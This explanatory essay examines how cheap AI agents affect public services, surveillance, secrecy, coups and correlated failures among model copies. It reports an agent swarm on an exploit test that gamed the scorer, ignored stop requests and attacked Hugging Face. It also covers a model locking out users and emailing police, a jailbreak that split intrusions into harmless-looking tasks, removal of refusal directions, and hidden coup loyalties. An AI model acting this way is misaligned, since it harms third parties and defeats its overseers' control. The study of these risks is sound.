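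Staff contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment, according to Planning Magazine. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many comments were fake, and the agency never established that AI had written them. It is also not known whether the comments changed the board's decision. Submitting a comment under a stolen name is the same offence that people committed in 2017. The agency is considering a check that each sender is human.

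In a smaller British example, Peters, a journalist who covers local government, reports that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. He also describes a surge in parking appeals and freedom of information requests but gives no count. English councils may refuse information requests that are vexatious or too expensive to answer. But Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that, under the official guidance, councils judge whether a request is vexatious by its burden, motive and value, not by how it was written. This makes it hard to refuse a polite, well-argued request from a chatbot as vexatious.

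Governments elsewhere have tried a variety of measures, which Schmitz and colleagues describe:

| Service | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Freedom of information requests, Australia | Considered bringing back fees |
| Consultation on energy policy, Japan | Blocked some internet addresses and dismissed comments in batches |
| Objections to property valuations, Netherlands | Stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on some kinds of request |
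| Online civil claims, South Korea | Set up a service to check whether case numbers are real |
| Disability benefit, Brazil | Improved its detection of AI-generated medical certificates |

They judge that the responses appear to have worked so far, and that the strain is modest compared with earlier mass comment campaigns. Dismissing comments in batches saves work, but it treats a resident who used a chatbot to express a real worry as part of the campaign.

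Automated replies have a longer history in copyright. American law lets a copyright owner demand that a website take down infringing material. McKenna and Hartzog describe how platforms could receive so many notices that handling each one individually became enormously expensive. That gave platforms a strong reason to build automated systems such as YouTube's Content ID. These systems are far more efficient, but they also block some lawful uses of copyrighted work.

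McKenna and Hartzog class the takedown notices as "scale is more", because the burden of the notices simply grew until the platforms changed how they responded. By the same reasoning, a consultation office that turns to software because it has 20,000 letters to read faces a difference of degree. The people whose lawful videos are removed still bear a new burden, but it comes from the platforms' response.

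### When the new claims are valid

The old volume of requests was often not the right one, though much of the alarm assumes it was. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, with no AI involved, reports rose by 33%, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. Most likely, residents had always noticed these problems but hadn't thought them worth the trouble of reporting. Some governments also know that complicated procedures keep people from claiming what the law entitles them to, and a few keep the procedures complicated on purpose.

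Shah and Levy's figures give some support to this view. If easier drafting had mostly attracted hopeless cases, results should have got worse. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 63%, compared with 60% before AI, while the share that settled rose from roughly 20% to 23%. Because there are so many more cases, the number of settlements more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900. However, some defendants settle weak claims to be rid of them, so a settlement doesn't prove that the plaintiff was right. Results also had little room to get worse, since self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

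Institutions can also use AI to read submissions, just as people use it to write them. *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), from the UK housing ministry (MHCLG), reports a trial in which a model built for Cambridge's planners summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, a job that took staff 18.5 hours. At that speed, the 208 days of reading would take about three. MHCLG has since backed another pilot, described in *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). In a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had introduced AI tools in response, mostly to handle a single step.

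A summary that sorts comments by theme helps the office see what arguments people are making, but not how many people are making them. If 1,588 objections come from one campaign, an accurate summary will report strong opposition. *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, by a commentator who writes as longwall, proposes word limits for comments on planning applications. Limits would make each comment shorter, but a model can write 1,588 short objections as easily as long ones.

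Faster reading helps least when the new claims are valid. Software can easily reject a hopeless claim, but a valid one obliges the institution to act. Stenberg's team has to repair each real flaw, and a benefits office has to pay each person who qualifies. Claims companies have long filed in bulk for payments such as flight delay compensation, but they take a share of the money, so small claims are rarely worth their trouble. An agent that costs pennies could pursue those too. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If agents found everyone who was entitled and applied on their behalf, the department would have to find more money or cut the benefit, and faster processing would only make it do so sooner.

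## Work that once needed many willing people

A shortage of willing workers has limited what the state, or anyone else with power, could do to the public. People who wanted to watch a million others, hide a crime or overthrow a government have needed many helpers. They have had to pay, persuade and trust these helpers, any of whom could refuse, do the job badly, talk to a journalist or quit.

Fleets of agents may supply the labour without this check. Carlini makes this argument about surveillance. Until recently, he writes, a person had to do the watching, and that person might find the work creepy or wrong and refuse to continue or tell the press. He expects that a model will never do either. His argument combines two claims, that agents reduce the number of people an operator needs and that agents don't object as people do. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an operator could need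 far fewer people even if agents sometimes refused.

### What it costs to follow someone

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what the FBI would pay to follow one suspect secretly. A lone pursuer soon gets noticed or loses the suspect, so they assumed a team of five agents in five cars, one for each direction the suspect might take and one to move ahead. At $50 an hour for each agent's pay and benefits and $5 an hour for each car, the team would cost $275 an hour. Two agents would need an hour to fit a GPS tracker and another hour to remove it, so a month of tracking would cost $240, including a $40 subscription.

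| Method | Agents on duty throughout | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | 5 | $184,800 | $275 |
| Radio beeper, followed by one car | 2 | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | 0 | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | 0 | $30 | $0.04 |

These figures exclude the cost of buying equipment. The beeper saved money, but two agents still had to drive after the suspect. The cost fell to less than 1% of the beeper's only when nobody had to stay on duty.

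American courts have treated this collapse as a new legal question. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, but in the 1980s the Supreme Court allowed police to track cars with beepers because nobody could expect privacy on public roads. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a man's car by GPS for 28 days. All nine justices called this a search, but they disagreed about why. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority relied on police having attached a device to the car, while Justice Alito and the three justices who joined his opinion relied on the length of the monitoring. Justice Sotomayor joined the majority but agreed with Alito about long monitoring, so five of the nine justices accepted that following someone in public for long enough can be a search.

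Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." He reasoned that watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and that few investigations were important enough to justify that.

The Court went further in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records with a court order that required less than the probable cause needed for a warrant (Justia, *Carpenter v. United States*, 2018). The Court held that police need a warrant for such records (McCubbin, *Summary*, 2018). It later found in *Chatrie v. United States* that people can also reasonably expect privacy in location data held by Google. Google's records give a phone's position to within about twenty metres, roughly every two minutes. The Court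 stressed that they let police reconstruct the movements of any number of people "with no real effort".

Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule that judges could apply to the next technology, under which a new method violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of the method it replaces. The rule matches the Court's decisions, since the beeper was only 2.6 times cheaper than five cars while GPS was nearly 300 times cheaper than the beeper. They concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. They also expect critics to say that the rule punishes police for being efficient, and answer that they object only to radical increases in police power without new legal limits.

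The rule also fails when prices fall in several steps, because it compares each method with the one just before it. Three successive fivefold price cuts would never trigger it, although together they make surveillance 125 times cheaper. The price of using AI models tends to fall in steps like these.

A large price cut doesn't by itself produce a new kind of effect. Alito's opinion comes closer to describing one, because he accepted short periods of tracking but objected to long ones, which reveal a person's whole pattern of life. McKenna and Hartzog make a similar point about the number of devices. One doorbell camera with facial recognition identifies whoever comes to the door, but enough of them would leave few public places where anyone could stay anonymous. GPS trackers, phones and doorbells did or could do all this without agents, so the case that agents differ in kind has to rest on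 what happens to the records afterwards.

### Reading the records

Bankston and Soltani counted the cost of collecting a suspect's locations but not the cost of reviewing them. The omission hardly matters for a single suspect, but reviewing becomes the main expense for a whole population.

As an invented example, suppose an analyst needs eight hours to review a month of one person's movements and messages. At $50 an hour that costs $400, more than the GPS tracker. Doing it for a million people would cost $400 million a month and occupy about 37,000 analysts, each working the 2,600 hours a year that Bankston and Soltani assume. If an agent did the reading for $20 a person, the bill would fall to $20 million a month, and a small office could run the operation. Besides saving the state money, this would matter to the people under surveillance, because there would no longer be 37,000 analysts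 who knew what the state was doing.

Carlini extends the argument to petty offences. Almost every driver speeds occasionally or has driven with a broken tail light, and most escape punishment because a police officer has to see the offence and decide it is worth the time. Systems that watch everyone could enforce every rule. He expects officials to defend such systems by saying no human has looked at anyone's data, and he doubts that mistakes would deter them. If a system wrongly flagged one person in 3,000, it would accuse about 330 innocent people in every million.

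One objection is that dictatorships have never had much trouble finding people to carry out surveillance. By 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and around 189,000 informants in a country of some 16 million people. A state can therefore watch its population closely without AI, but the Stasi needed about one full-time employee for every 180 inhabitants to do it. Few governments could afford to employ that share of their population or trust so many employees. AI agents would make the biggest difference to governments that could not, as with paid propaganda.

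In early 2026, Anthropic and the US defence department disagreed over this use of models. Anthropic supplied Claude to the department but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, and Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of any person's life. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The department then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

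The two statements are less contradictory than they sound. *Carpenter* limits what police can force a phone company to hand over, while Amodei was worried about data that anyone can buy. A department could sincerely promise to obey the law and still have a model read purchased records on millions of people, though that doesn't show that this department planned to. The dispute does show that when a model does the reading, a refusal can come from the company that supplies it. One company objected, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost at once, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. A department can replace a supplier by signing another contract, which is much easier than replacing tens of thousands of analysts.

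### How many people can keep a secret

Workers who don't refuse may still talk. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long a secret lasts. He wanted to show that supposed plots such as a faked moon landing would involve too many people to stay hidden, but the model applies to any group with something to hide:

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

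N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that a given one of them reveals it in a year, on purpose or by accident. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them keep the secret for a year, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one does not. L is the chance that the secret is out after t years.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that did come out:

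| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| Unsound forensic methods at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He also used high counts of the people involved, including every employee of the National Security Agency in the first case, because a larger group lowers the estimated leak rate per person. He then used the lowest of the three estimates, about four leaks per million people per year.

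To take an example that is not in Grimes's paper, suppose an operation needs 10,000 people who know what they are taking part in, and agents reduce that number to 50. With the lowest estimate of p, the term in square brackets is 0.0401 for 10,000 people. Over ten years, the exponent is −0.401 and L is 33%. For 50 people, L over the same period is 0.2%.

| Chance of exposure within ten years | Lowest estimate of p | Highest estimate of p |
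|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 50 people | 0.2% | 11% |

The chance that a secret is exposed depends at least as much on how likely each person is to leak it (p) as on how many people know it (N), and the evidence for p is poor. Grimes estimated p from three secrets, all of which had been exposed. Including undiscovered secrets would lower the estimate, but they can't be counted. Grimes acknowledges this bias and thinks his generous counts of the people involved more than make up for it, which may be true but can't be checked.

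The model also assumes that one leak is enough to end a secret, but two of his own cases suggest that someone with influence also has to listen. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about bad forensic methods, and they ignored him for years. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until 1972.

The model also has mathematical problems. The square bracket can never exceed one, so even with a million conspirators the model takes three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. And if a group's members gradually die, the chance that the secret is already out can rise to 38% after 29 years and then fall under the 2016 formula, which is impossible because people can't unlearn the secret. Grimes fixed the second problem in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*,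 by adding up the risk over time. When the number of people stays constant, as in the illustration, both versions give the same result.

The most important uncertainty for agents is who counts towards N. Only people who understand the secret can reveal it, and organisations have long divided work so that most staff don't understand it. A clerk who approves fuel deliveries doesn't need to know that the trucks carry prisoners. If only 50 of the 10,000 knew, replacing the other 9,950 with agents barely makes the secret safer. Agents protect a secret most when they replace people who would have to understand it to do their work, such as those who read a dissident's letters and decide which friends to arrest.

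Agents can also expose a secret plot, because they usually leave logs of each command and message, and a company that rents out the model may read them. Human plotters who meet in person leave no comparable record. But an operator who runs a model on his own machines can delete the logs or never keep them, and even a complete log exposes the plot only if an outsider reads it.

Some models have reported wrongdoing on their own. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes tests in which the model had tools and instructions to act boldly. When it came across serious wrongdoing by its users, it sometimes locked them out of their systems or emailed the press and the police. Anthropic advised users to be careful with such instructions, since a model can misread what it sees. So p is not always zero for a machine, but the developer can raise or lower it by training,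 and an operator would naturally pick a model that does not report wrongdoing.

### Taking power and keeping it

On 13 March 1920, soldiers occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as head of the German government. The elected ministers fled. But many civil servants refused to work for Kapp, and a general strike stopped trains, gas and electricity. Kapp had enough armed men to take the capital, but too few people were willing to help him run the country, and he gave up within five days.

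Davidson, with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, that AI could remove this obstacle. They worry about systems more capable than today's agents, which could replace officials and soldiers as well as office staff. They describe three ways in which a small group could use them:

- A head of state or a general could insist that the government's AI systems obey him personally, including when his orders are illegal.
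- Someone who builds AI systems could give them a secret loyalty. The army or the civil service would then adopt systems that work normally until he needs them.
- A few people inside a company or government could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might stop them.

To counter these dangers, they want developers to build systems that obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to inspect systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the most capable models.

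One objection is that a successful coup often needs few active supporters. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, Naunihal Singh argues that most officers want to avoid fighting one another and side with whoever they expect to win. A small group that captures the radio station and sounds confident may therefore need to persuade the army only that it will win. If he is right, a lack of helpers has not been the main obstacle to seizing power, and agents would matter more after the coup, when the new rulers have to collect taxes, pay soldiers and keep offices open.

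Agents could have replaced only some of the people who refused to work for Kapp. Today's agents could have written many of the letters and processed many of the payments that civil servants refused to handle, but they could not have driven the trains or kept the power stations running. For that work, a government facing a strike would need robots or people willing to replace the strikers. Similarly, a drone can replace a soldier who would not shoot, but people still have to build, load and repair it.

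The people who maintain the machines keep some of the leverage that soldiers had. If 500 technicians maintain the machines that replaced 10,000 soldiers, each technician's refusal matters more than a soldier's did. But it is also easier to select 500 loyal people and pay them well than to do the same for 10,000. Conscripts come from much the same kinds of families as the crowd they face, while a small technical staff may have little in common with it.

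### Losing leverage without a coup

The public can lose influence without anyone plotting against it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. A state has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated if it taxes their wages, and to keep them loyal if it might need them to fight. Employers must offer terms that workers will accept. If AI systems did most of the work and fighting, these incentives would weaken, even if no laws changed.

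Kulveit and colleagues think that people's loss of influence in one area would speed up losses in others. If most tax revenue came from a few companies that own AI systems, the government would have a strong reason to listen to those companies, which could press for rules that make it easier to replace more workers. Voters could object, but they could no longer back that up by striking. Each step could look sensible to the firm or ministry that took it.

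Grace adds that professional spin already makes politics hard to follow, and that it would be harder still if vast amounts of artificial thinking went into the spin.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Most no longer work, and none will be called up to fight, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. So political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in societies where most other adults work, pay taxes and could strike if a government abolished elections. Nobody has seen whether voting rights would last if almost no one were needed for work or fighting.

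The public would lose its leverage only if AI replaced most workers, including the ones who now check its work, and that requires much more than cheap agents. When an agent handles routine office tasks and an employee checks the results, the employee keeps most of her bargaining power, and perhaps gains some if she is hard to replace. The mechanism is plausible, but the agents of 2026 are weak evidence that it has begun.

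### Orders that a model refuses

Carlini's claim that a model will never refuse is too strong for commercial models, whose developers train them to refuse many harmful requests. The useful measure is how often these models refuse orders that people would refuse.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues tested whether language models follow dishonest instructions more readily than people do. In one task, participants earned more money for higher reported die rolls and could delegate the reporting, some to another person and others to a language model. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the models were far more likely than people to obey. Warnings against dishonesty reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. An explicit ban on cheating in that task worked best, but it had to be in the user's request,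 and an operator who wants the agent to cheat will not include it.

The stakes in that experiment were small, and developers train models hardest to refuse serious crimes. Even for serious crimes, though, a user can hide the purpose of the work. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and divided the intrusions into small tasks that looked harmless. Officials have long hidden the purpose of work from human staff in the same way. But staff who work together for months talk to each other and notice where the results go, whereas an agent often has only the information its operator gives it.

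Anthropic has tried to build the old check on power into its models. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the model should behave. It says that people seizing power illegitimately have historically needed the help of many soldiers, officials and employees. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to take part, even if Anthropic makes the request. Such a refusal could be stronger than a human one in some respects, because a model has no family to threaten and does not need a salary.

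A refusal of this sort still depends on very few people. Thousands of soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd each have to decide whether to obey, but if the force consists of agents running on one model, its developer has largely made that decision months earlier for every copy. Whoever writes the model's rules also has to foresee the situation, and can change the rules later. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says it trains some models for specialised uses that don't fully fit the constitution. A government that buys a specialised model may therefore get different refusals from those described publicly.

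Whoever holds a copy of an open model can decide whether it refuses requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that removing refusals takes little work. They gave 13 open chat models harmful and harmless requests and compared the numbers inside the models. The average difference between the two sets gave a single direction, a particular combination of those numbers, that was strongly linked to refusing. When they erased this direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and did about as well as before on most other tasks.

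This method may work less well on later models. But a government or criminal group with its own copy of a model can keep trying other methods in private, and it needs only one to work to get as many obedient instances as its chips can run. By contrast, a commander whose soldiers refuse has to persuade or replace them one at a time, in front of the rest of the army.

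## How a population of copies differs from a crowd of people

A developer's decision about what a model will refuse applies to every copy, and so does anything the model has learned wrongly. A thousand people hired for the same job had different parents and teachers, and they can exchange information only as fast as they can talk. Instances of one model share nearly everything that shaped them, and they can exchange messages faster than anyone can read them. Shared origins and fast communication matter only when there are many instances, so they are better candidates for a difference in kind than anything a single agent can do.

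### A thousand instances and three opinions

Suppose a thousand clerks each decide one case a day and get one in a hundred wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, about ten cases go wrong on a typical day and rarely more than twenty. Suppose a thousand instances of an AI agent do the same work with the same error rate, but always err together. On 99 days out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and on the remaining day every case does. An office that can correct twenty mistakes a day could fix all the clerks' mistakes almost every day, but it would leave 980 cases uncorrected on the day the instances err.

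Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation between two judges' errors, r, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Averaging N unrelated judgments divides the variance, which measures how far the average strays by chance, by N. When the errors are correlated, the variance shrinks less, to (1 + (N − 1)r)/N of its original size. The number of unrelated judgments that would give the same variance is therefore:

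effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies this formula to teams of language models. The formula is exact if every pair has the same correlation and approximate otherwise.

| Correlation r | 10 judgments | 1,000 judgments | 1,000,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
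| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between instances is r, they are equivalent to at most 1/r independent judges, however many instances there are. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand instances are equivalent to about 3.3 independent judges, and adding another 999,000 barely changes that number.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) warns that the effective number alone doesn't determine how much a majority vote helps. Suppose each of a thousand instances is right 60% of the time. On 30% of questions they all give one common answer, and on the rest they answer independently, which makes r equal to 0.3. The majority is almost always right when they answer independently and right 60% of the time when they don't, so it is right on 88% of questions. A majority of three independent judges of the same skill would be right on only 65%. Voting among copies is therefore still worthwhile, but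 on 12% of questions all thousand are wrong together, and no vote among them can reveal the error.

### How alike models err

Mixing models from different companies may not avoid the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested hundreds of models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-rating task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, chance alone would produce agreement a third of the time. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

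More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors. This is a problem for anyone who relies on variety among models, because operators naturally choose accurate ones. But part of the similarity may come from the tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and on some of these they agreed because the official answer was wrong. As models improve, faulty questions probably make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes.

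Still, the pattern turns up in very different work. On questions about Colombian law, the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the vote gave no way to identify which one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families was worth about two independent ones, which by the formula implies a correlation of about 0.44.

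*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 between the answers of five models. This doesn't measure the correlation between their errors, since five models that were always right would score 1.

People's errors are correlated too. Clerks trained from one manual misread the same paragraph, and even a slight correlation matters. In the table, r = 0.01 makes a thousand clerks equivalent to only 91 independent ones. A large organisation that replaces a thousand staff with copies therefore loses far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. On this point, copies probably differ from staff in degree, though the difference is large.

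### One ranking for every employer

Sharing a model can do harm even when the model is better than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own manager's ranking or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than any manager.

In an invented example of how the harm comes about, two firms pick in random order from ten candidates, one of whom is outstanding. A manager ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either gets it wrong, the outstanding candidate is equally likely to be in any of the other nine places.

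| Who ranks the candidates | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Managers at both firms | 38% | 75% |
| The algorithm at one firm, a manager at the other | 53% with the algorithm, 33% with the manager | 85% |
| The algorithm at both firms | 37% | 73% |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but once both have switched, both are slightly worse off than before. The second firm to pick now gets the second name on the list that led to the first firm's mistake, instead of a fresh opinion that could correct it.

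The loss in this example is small, and small losses may be typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other economic models of shared algorithms. Overall welfare is also a poor measure of the harm to a candidate whom the shared ranking puts last everywhere, the person McKenna and Hartzog had in mind when they wrote about losing a career instead of a job.

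### Investors that run together

Financial regulators have worried about copies because when many investors sell at once, the price falls for all of them, and the fall may lead others to sell. Investors who expect this have a reason to sell before the others do.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated such a run on a mutual fund in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article in the European Central Bank's research bulletin that gives its authors' own views. Each AI investor decided whether to withdraw its money. If the fund's investments were bad enough, it would fail whatever the investors did, and if they were good enough, it would survive even if everyone withdrew. In between, the outcome depended on what the investors expected one another to do.

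They compared two sorts of investor. One sort was Q-learning programs, which are much simpler than language models and learn by trial and error, adjusting a score for each action after each result. These programs all took their money out, even when the fund was sound. During training, some had stayed in a fund that failed and received nothing, which lowered their score for staying. Once a program has stopped choosing to stay, it rarely tries staying again, so its score for staying usually remains low even if staying would now pay.

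The language models never withdrew when the fund was sound. When its condition was in the middle range, they behaved unpredictably, and some left while others stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. Economic theory allows two outcomes in that range, everyone staying or everyone leaving, and the models differed in which one they predicted. When Anand and colleagues gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their predictions converged and they acted more alike.

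Copies of a model don't always act alike. In these simulations, identical models made different choices where their instructions left the answer open, and their choices became more similar when they had separate information. The simulations included no human investors, though, so they can't show whether people would have run more or less often.

In an April 2026 assessment quoted in CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found that the financial system had not yet adopted agents in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The same article quotes a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that warned of "model monocultures".

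In a commentary, a hydrologist in Calgary who had never traded anything objects that regulators are watching banks while people like him build trading agents at home, mostly on the same few models. He has a point about what regulators can see. But he also claims that a program trading $10,000 adds as much risk as one trading $10 million. That can't be right, because prices respond to how much money moves, so a great many small programs would have to act alike to match one large fund.

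### Agents that influence one another

So far the copies have barely communicated. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the ways in which interacting agents can fail by what the agents are trying to achieve:

- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, such as two delivery agents that each wait for the other to move.
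- Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, even when each agent serves its own operator faithfully.
- Collusion is cooperation where the public needs competition, as when sellers' pricing programs all settle on a high price.

All of these happen among people, and Hammond and colleagues say the factors behind them are not specific to AI. But they argue that the details differ enough with AI agents to need separate study, and that testing agents one at a time will miss the problems.

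*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on how many agents it takes to change a habit that a whole population has adopted. No test of a single agent could replace it. In each round, two agents picked at random each chose a word without seeing the other's. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last three encounters, and no word was worth more than another. Once every agent used the same word, the researchers added "committed" agents, which always used a different one.

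The number of committed agents needed to change a population's word depended heavily on the words involved. In a population running on a DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the population could move everyone from one particular word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. In another case, the population switched words without any committed agents, and no number of them could reverse the switch. Some changes that were impossible directly could be made through a third word. Flint and colleagues calculated these figures for very large populations, using a mathematical model that they checked against simulations with real language models.

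People can be as easy to move as the agents, whose threshold was 3%. Flint and colleagues cite historical cases of linguistic or political change in which a committed minority of 0.3% was enough, though in a laboratory game about 25% of the human players had to be committed. The 3% result came from an experiment that used small models and arbitrary words, with nothing at stake. An agent with instructions from its operator may be harder to sway.

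The more unusual danger is that an attacker could rehearse. If he knows which open model a population of agents runs on, he can run his own copies in private and try as many times as he likes to find words or arguments that sway them before he approaches the real population. A propagandist can test messages on focus groups, but not on exact copies of the voters.

### 1,200 agents on a message board

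The best-documented case of agents acting together was accidental. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone, but several hundred ended up attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a message board that AI agents improvised. The report draws on six days that two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent examining records at OpenAI. The agents wrote messages into the names of folders that other agents could read, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The board began on the evening of 8 July, when one agent asked for help. Within hours,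 more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. At its height on 11 July, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Roughly 95% of the attackers were instances of a single research model that OpenAI had not planned to release.

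Many of the agents had been given tasks that probably couldn't be done. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined. According to its labels, 97 were interested in how the test was scored, 89 were interested in finding solutions, 25 had been assigned the work by another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

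Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring program so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI calls looking up solutions "a primary driver". The two accounts are closer than they seem, since OpenAI also says that most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating and carried on because they believed the program would check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days acting on the same false belief without improving their scores. Some had picked up the belief from a published paper and passed it on through the board.

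The agents also organised themselves. They invented mailboxes, rules for pausing one another's work and, after one agent impersonated another, digital signatures. One agent sent hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. But agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to stop.

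The copies did not all behave alike, just as people in a crowd do not. Some read the board, called the attack unethical and left. Others hesitated and then gave in. One had reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

It is harder to judge whether events moved too fast for people to follow. The attack was under way on 11 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, but that delay mostly reflects a lack of supervision. OpenAI says a monitoring system like the one it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The investigation is better evidence, because the board held about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, and the three investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them. This took around $400,000 worth of computing, and the agents made mistakes that the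 investigators did not notice for some time.

### Panics before agents

Automated systems did harm faster than people could react long before they could write messages. In the flash crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report, the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the crash to an already nervous market and one large sale. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace that depended on how much others were trading but not on the price.

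High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This raised the volume of trading, so the selling program sold faster. Trading in the contracts then halted automatically for five seconds, and their price began to recover.

None of these programs could read a news story or had anything like a belief about the others. They could trigger one another with only a rule for reacting to volume, because their reactions produced more volume. Agents built on language models are usually much slower, since they write out their reasoning before they act.

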